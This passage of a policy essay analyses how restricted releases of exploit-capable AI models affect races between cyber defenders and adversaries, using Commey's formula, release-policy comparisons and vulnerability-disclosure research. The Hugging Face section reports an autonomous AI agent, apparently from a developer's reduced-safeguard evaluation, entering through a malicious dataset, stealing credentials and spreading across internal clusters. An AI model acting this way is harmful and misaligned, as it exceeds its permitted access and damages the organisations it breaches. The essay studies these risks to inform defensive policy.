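The last factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication. The fraction in front is the chance that the defenders finish first.

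In Commey's example, a long window achieves very little. Defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5 a year) and adversaries three months (λ = 4 a year). A one-year window gives the defenders an 11 per cent chance of being first. Keeping the model private forever would barely improve this, since under the formula the chance cannot exceed μ / (μ + λ), or one in nine.

For a case closer to Claude Mythos Preview, suppose the developer never publishes its model and a substitute takes 140 days on average to appear, roughly as long as Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits stayed restricted. Then λ is 1/140, or 0.0071 a day. If the median defence time is 60 days, μ is ln 2 / 60, or 0.0116 a day, and the defenders have a 62 per cent chance of finishing first.

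| Median time for defence | Substitute takes 140 days on average | Substitute certain to arrive on day 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 62% | 80% |
| 180 days | 35% | 42% |

Defenders do better when the substitute's arrival date is certain, because a constant rate allows very early arrivals. At such a rate, with an average wait of 140 days, half of all substitutes arrive within 97 days and almost a fifth within a month. If the average stays the same but a substitute becomes more likely to arrive as time passes, the result falls between the two columns.

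These examples use a single λ for the open-weight route, but an adversary can also steal the weights, copy a hosted model's behaviour or buy access through an intermediary. When the routes are independent, their rates add. If theft alone would take 280 days on average, including it cuts the average wait from 140 days to 93, and the defenders' 62 per cent falls to 52. The open-closed gap covers only the open-weight route, so it tends to overestimate how long the best-equipped adversaries must wait.

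### Four release policies and a ranking that moves

Being first is only part of what matters, since restriction also delays useful work. Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, through a hosted service or to approved users
- a defender-first window, followed by public release
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who can look for a substitute; opportunistic adversaries, who mostly can't; and the many defenders outside any selected group. Publication after a time t benefits only those in each group who would otherwise still lack a substitute, a share of e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. In Commey's main example, this share after one year is 39 per cent for sophisticated adversaries, 50 per cent for defenders and close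 to 100 per cent for opportunists. Publication would therefore benefit a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries, but a still larger share of opportunists.

In that example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because the model allowed no window longer than two years. The inputs are also illustrative assumptions rather than measurements.

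Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards came first in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3 per cent when they were wider, compared with 33.4 per cent for release with safeguards in the wider ranges.

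The assumed benefits of openness affected the result more than the speed at which adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access came out best in 31.5 per cent of combinations when the assumed benefits were low and in 6.5 per cent when they were high. The corresponding figures were 25.3 per cent when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 per cent when they were fastest. Two people could therefore agree on all the timings and still disagree about publishing, because one of them values privacy, competition and local control more highly.

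### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Restrictions can also slow defenders when they most need help. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

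Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required sending them real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

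Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, blames the guardrails of American models, though Hugging Face did not name the providers. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

The company did not know at first which model had attacked it. Commey recounts that OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own cyber evaluations, run with reduced safeguards, and identified an unreleased research model as the main driver. The safeguards on public services had therefore blocked the defenders without restraining the attacker. They may still work against other attackers, and nobody has compared how well the models that refused would have done the same analysis.

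This case supports making capable models available to defenders, but publishing the weights is only one way to do so. Commey suggests that a provider could instead give identified incident responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals and full logging, or that critical organisations could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines. Hugging Face was lucky in its timing, since GLM-5.2's weights had been public for only about four weeks. It also had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which many hospitals lack.

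### Deadlines can change how fast defenders work

Security researchers faced a similar timing problem long before AI models could find flaws. Someone who discovers a vulnerability usually tells the software vendor first and waits before telling the public. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that sets the length of this protected period and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. They found that vendors typically patch later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period to hurry them. They also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

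In Commey's formula, by contrast, a longer window never slows the defenders. Suppose again that a substitute takes 140 days on average and the median defence takes 60. A 140-day window gives the defenders a 57 per cent chance of being first. Doubling the window raises this to 61 per cent if they keep working at the same speed, but lowers it to 44 per cent if they relax and take twice as long. A developer that extends a restriction without asking defenders for progress could make them less safe.

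Telling the public about a flaw also tells attackers. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) found that disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Those hackers will attack anyway, so disclosure helps them less.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models. When finding flaws becomes easy for everyone, keeping a flaw secret protects little, and the defenders' remaining advantage is a better model than the attackers have. In the paper's game, a developer decides how long only defenders may use a new model. Each week, each side attempts one step. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it.

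Their estimated success rates imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average to develop a working exploit from scratch, while a defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the defender usually finishes first. Upgrading both sides doesn't give the defender this lead. When Landolt and colleagues moved both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off.

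In Landolt and colleagues' main case, the best defender-only window is 24 weeks. With one vulnerability instead of two, it is 12 weeks. Both figures depend on an assumed cost of delay, and the success rates came from GPT-5.1 simulating a panel of five security experts. Landolt and colleagues therefore claim to have identified a good strategy rather than a precise duration.

A more serious problem is that they assume attackers stay a generation behind until the developer lets them catch up. If a substitute takes 140 days on average and arrives at a constant rate, the chance that none appears in 24 weeks (168 days) is 30 per cent. In reality, GLM-5.3's weights came out after 143 days. Their result is good evidence for giving defenders access first, but it only weakly supports the idea that a developer can keep defenders ahead for 24 weeks.

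### Using the delay to adapt

Toner argues for using such delays to prepare society, because permanent restriction would require increasingly intrusive controls as dangerous capabilities became cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that enforcement was feasible only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

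Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases for a limited time, and researchers can identify upcoming capabilities earlier. The second gives defenders more time without withholding a model from anyone. In the example where defenders take a median of 180 days to finish and a substitute is certain to arrive on day 140, starting work 60 days earlier raises the share who finish in time from 42 to 54 per cent. An adoption curve can't provide this early warning because it starts only once the model is public.

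*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* recommends staged release partly to provide time for adaptation, and sorts adaptive measures by where they interrupt harm. A company facing targeted scam emails can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise the messages (defence), or limit the damage after a break-in (remedy). Only some of these measures have to be in place before attackers get the model. A good recovery plan that is ready only after the first attack can still limit the damage from later ones.

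In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon warn that the time gained by restricting access to models will be wasted unless someone decides which defenders to help first, turns the models into tools they can use, and gets those tools to them. They compare restricted access to a lockdown. China's early success against COVID-19 gave it two years, but many elderly people were still unvaccinated when restrictions ended, and a large wave of deaths followed. Water utilities and hospitals are in a similar position to those elderly people, because they have few security staff and security companies have little reason to build products for them. One American programme is spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals, and Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund similar work elsewhere.

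Toner acknowledges that this strategy may fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several dangers could also arrive at once.

### When the rates are neither constant nor independent

Early results from Project Glasswing suggest that the defenders' rate depends on how much work they have. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that software maintainers had patched only 75 vulnerabilities as of a 22 May update, 45 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they lacked the capacity to design fixes. The count can't cover every participant, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws found by AI in April. Still, it shows that a better model can find flaws faster than small teams can repair them. Once that happens, further discoveries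 lengthen the queue and μ falls for each flaw.

Defenders also patch at different speeds, so a forecast based on an average rate is too optimistic about the slowest. Suppose 60 per cent of organisations have a median patching time of 14 days and the other 40 per cent have a median of a year. Half of all organisations are protected by day 32. A forecaster who saw only that overall median and assumed a constant rate would expect 95 per cent to be protected by day 140, but only 69 per cent would be. The organisations still unprotected are mostly the ones Ee and Kraprayoon worry about.

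Defenders may also have to win several races at once. If a criminal can use a flaw in any of ten programs, defenders have to patch all ten in time. If each program has an 80 per cent chance of being patched in time, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are is only about 11 per cent.

Commey acknowledges that the model excludes common shocks, which are events that affect both sides at once. Some do little harm. For example, a shock that doubles both rates leaves the defenders' chance at 62 per cent if the developer never publishes. A leak from the defenders' own group, as happened with Mistral's Miqu, is much worse. A 20 per cent chance of a leak at the end of the first week lowers the defenders' chance from 62 per cent to about 51. Admitting more defenders improves coverage but makes a leak more likely.

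When defenders publish a fix, they can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's use of public Firefox fixes showed. Under the formula, defenders win the race once a representative defender is protected, but the most dangerous days for those still unprotected may come just afterwards.

### Six missing measurements

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. Download records contribute little to most of them.

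| Quantity | What an adoption curve contributes |
|---|---|
| Time for sophisticated adversaries to get an adequate substitute by any route | Nothing on theft or private copies |
| Time and cost for different defenders to get one they can legally use | Little, because the records don't show who is a defender |
| Time from access to tested, deployed protection | Nothing |
| Number of attackers who depend on easy public access, and the harm they do | When they may arrive, but not how many there are or what they do |
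| Extra defensive work that wide access produces, and the relative cost of attack and protection | A hint, from derivatives made for security work |
| How often providers block legitimate defence, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house | Nothing |

The third is probably the easiest to collect, because organisations with early access can record when they received the model and finished each patch, and when users installed it. It also strongly affects the result, as the race against a 140-day substitute showed. Commey wants developers to tie a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. Developers would then have to collect these dates while the restriction is still in force, when they can still give more help to defenders who are falling behind.
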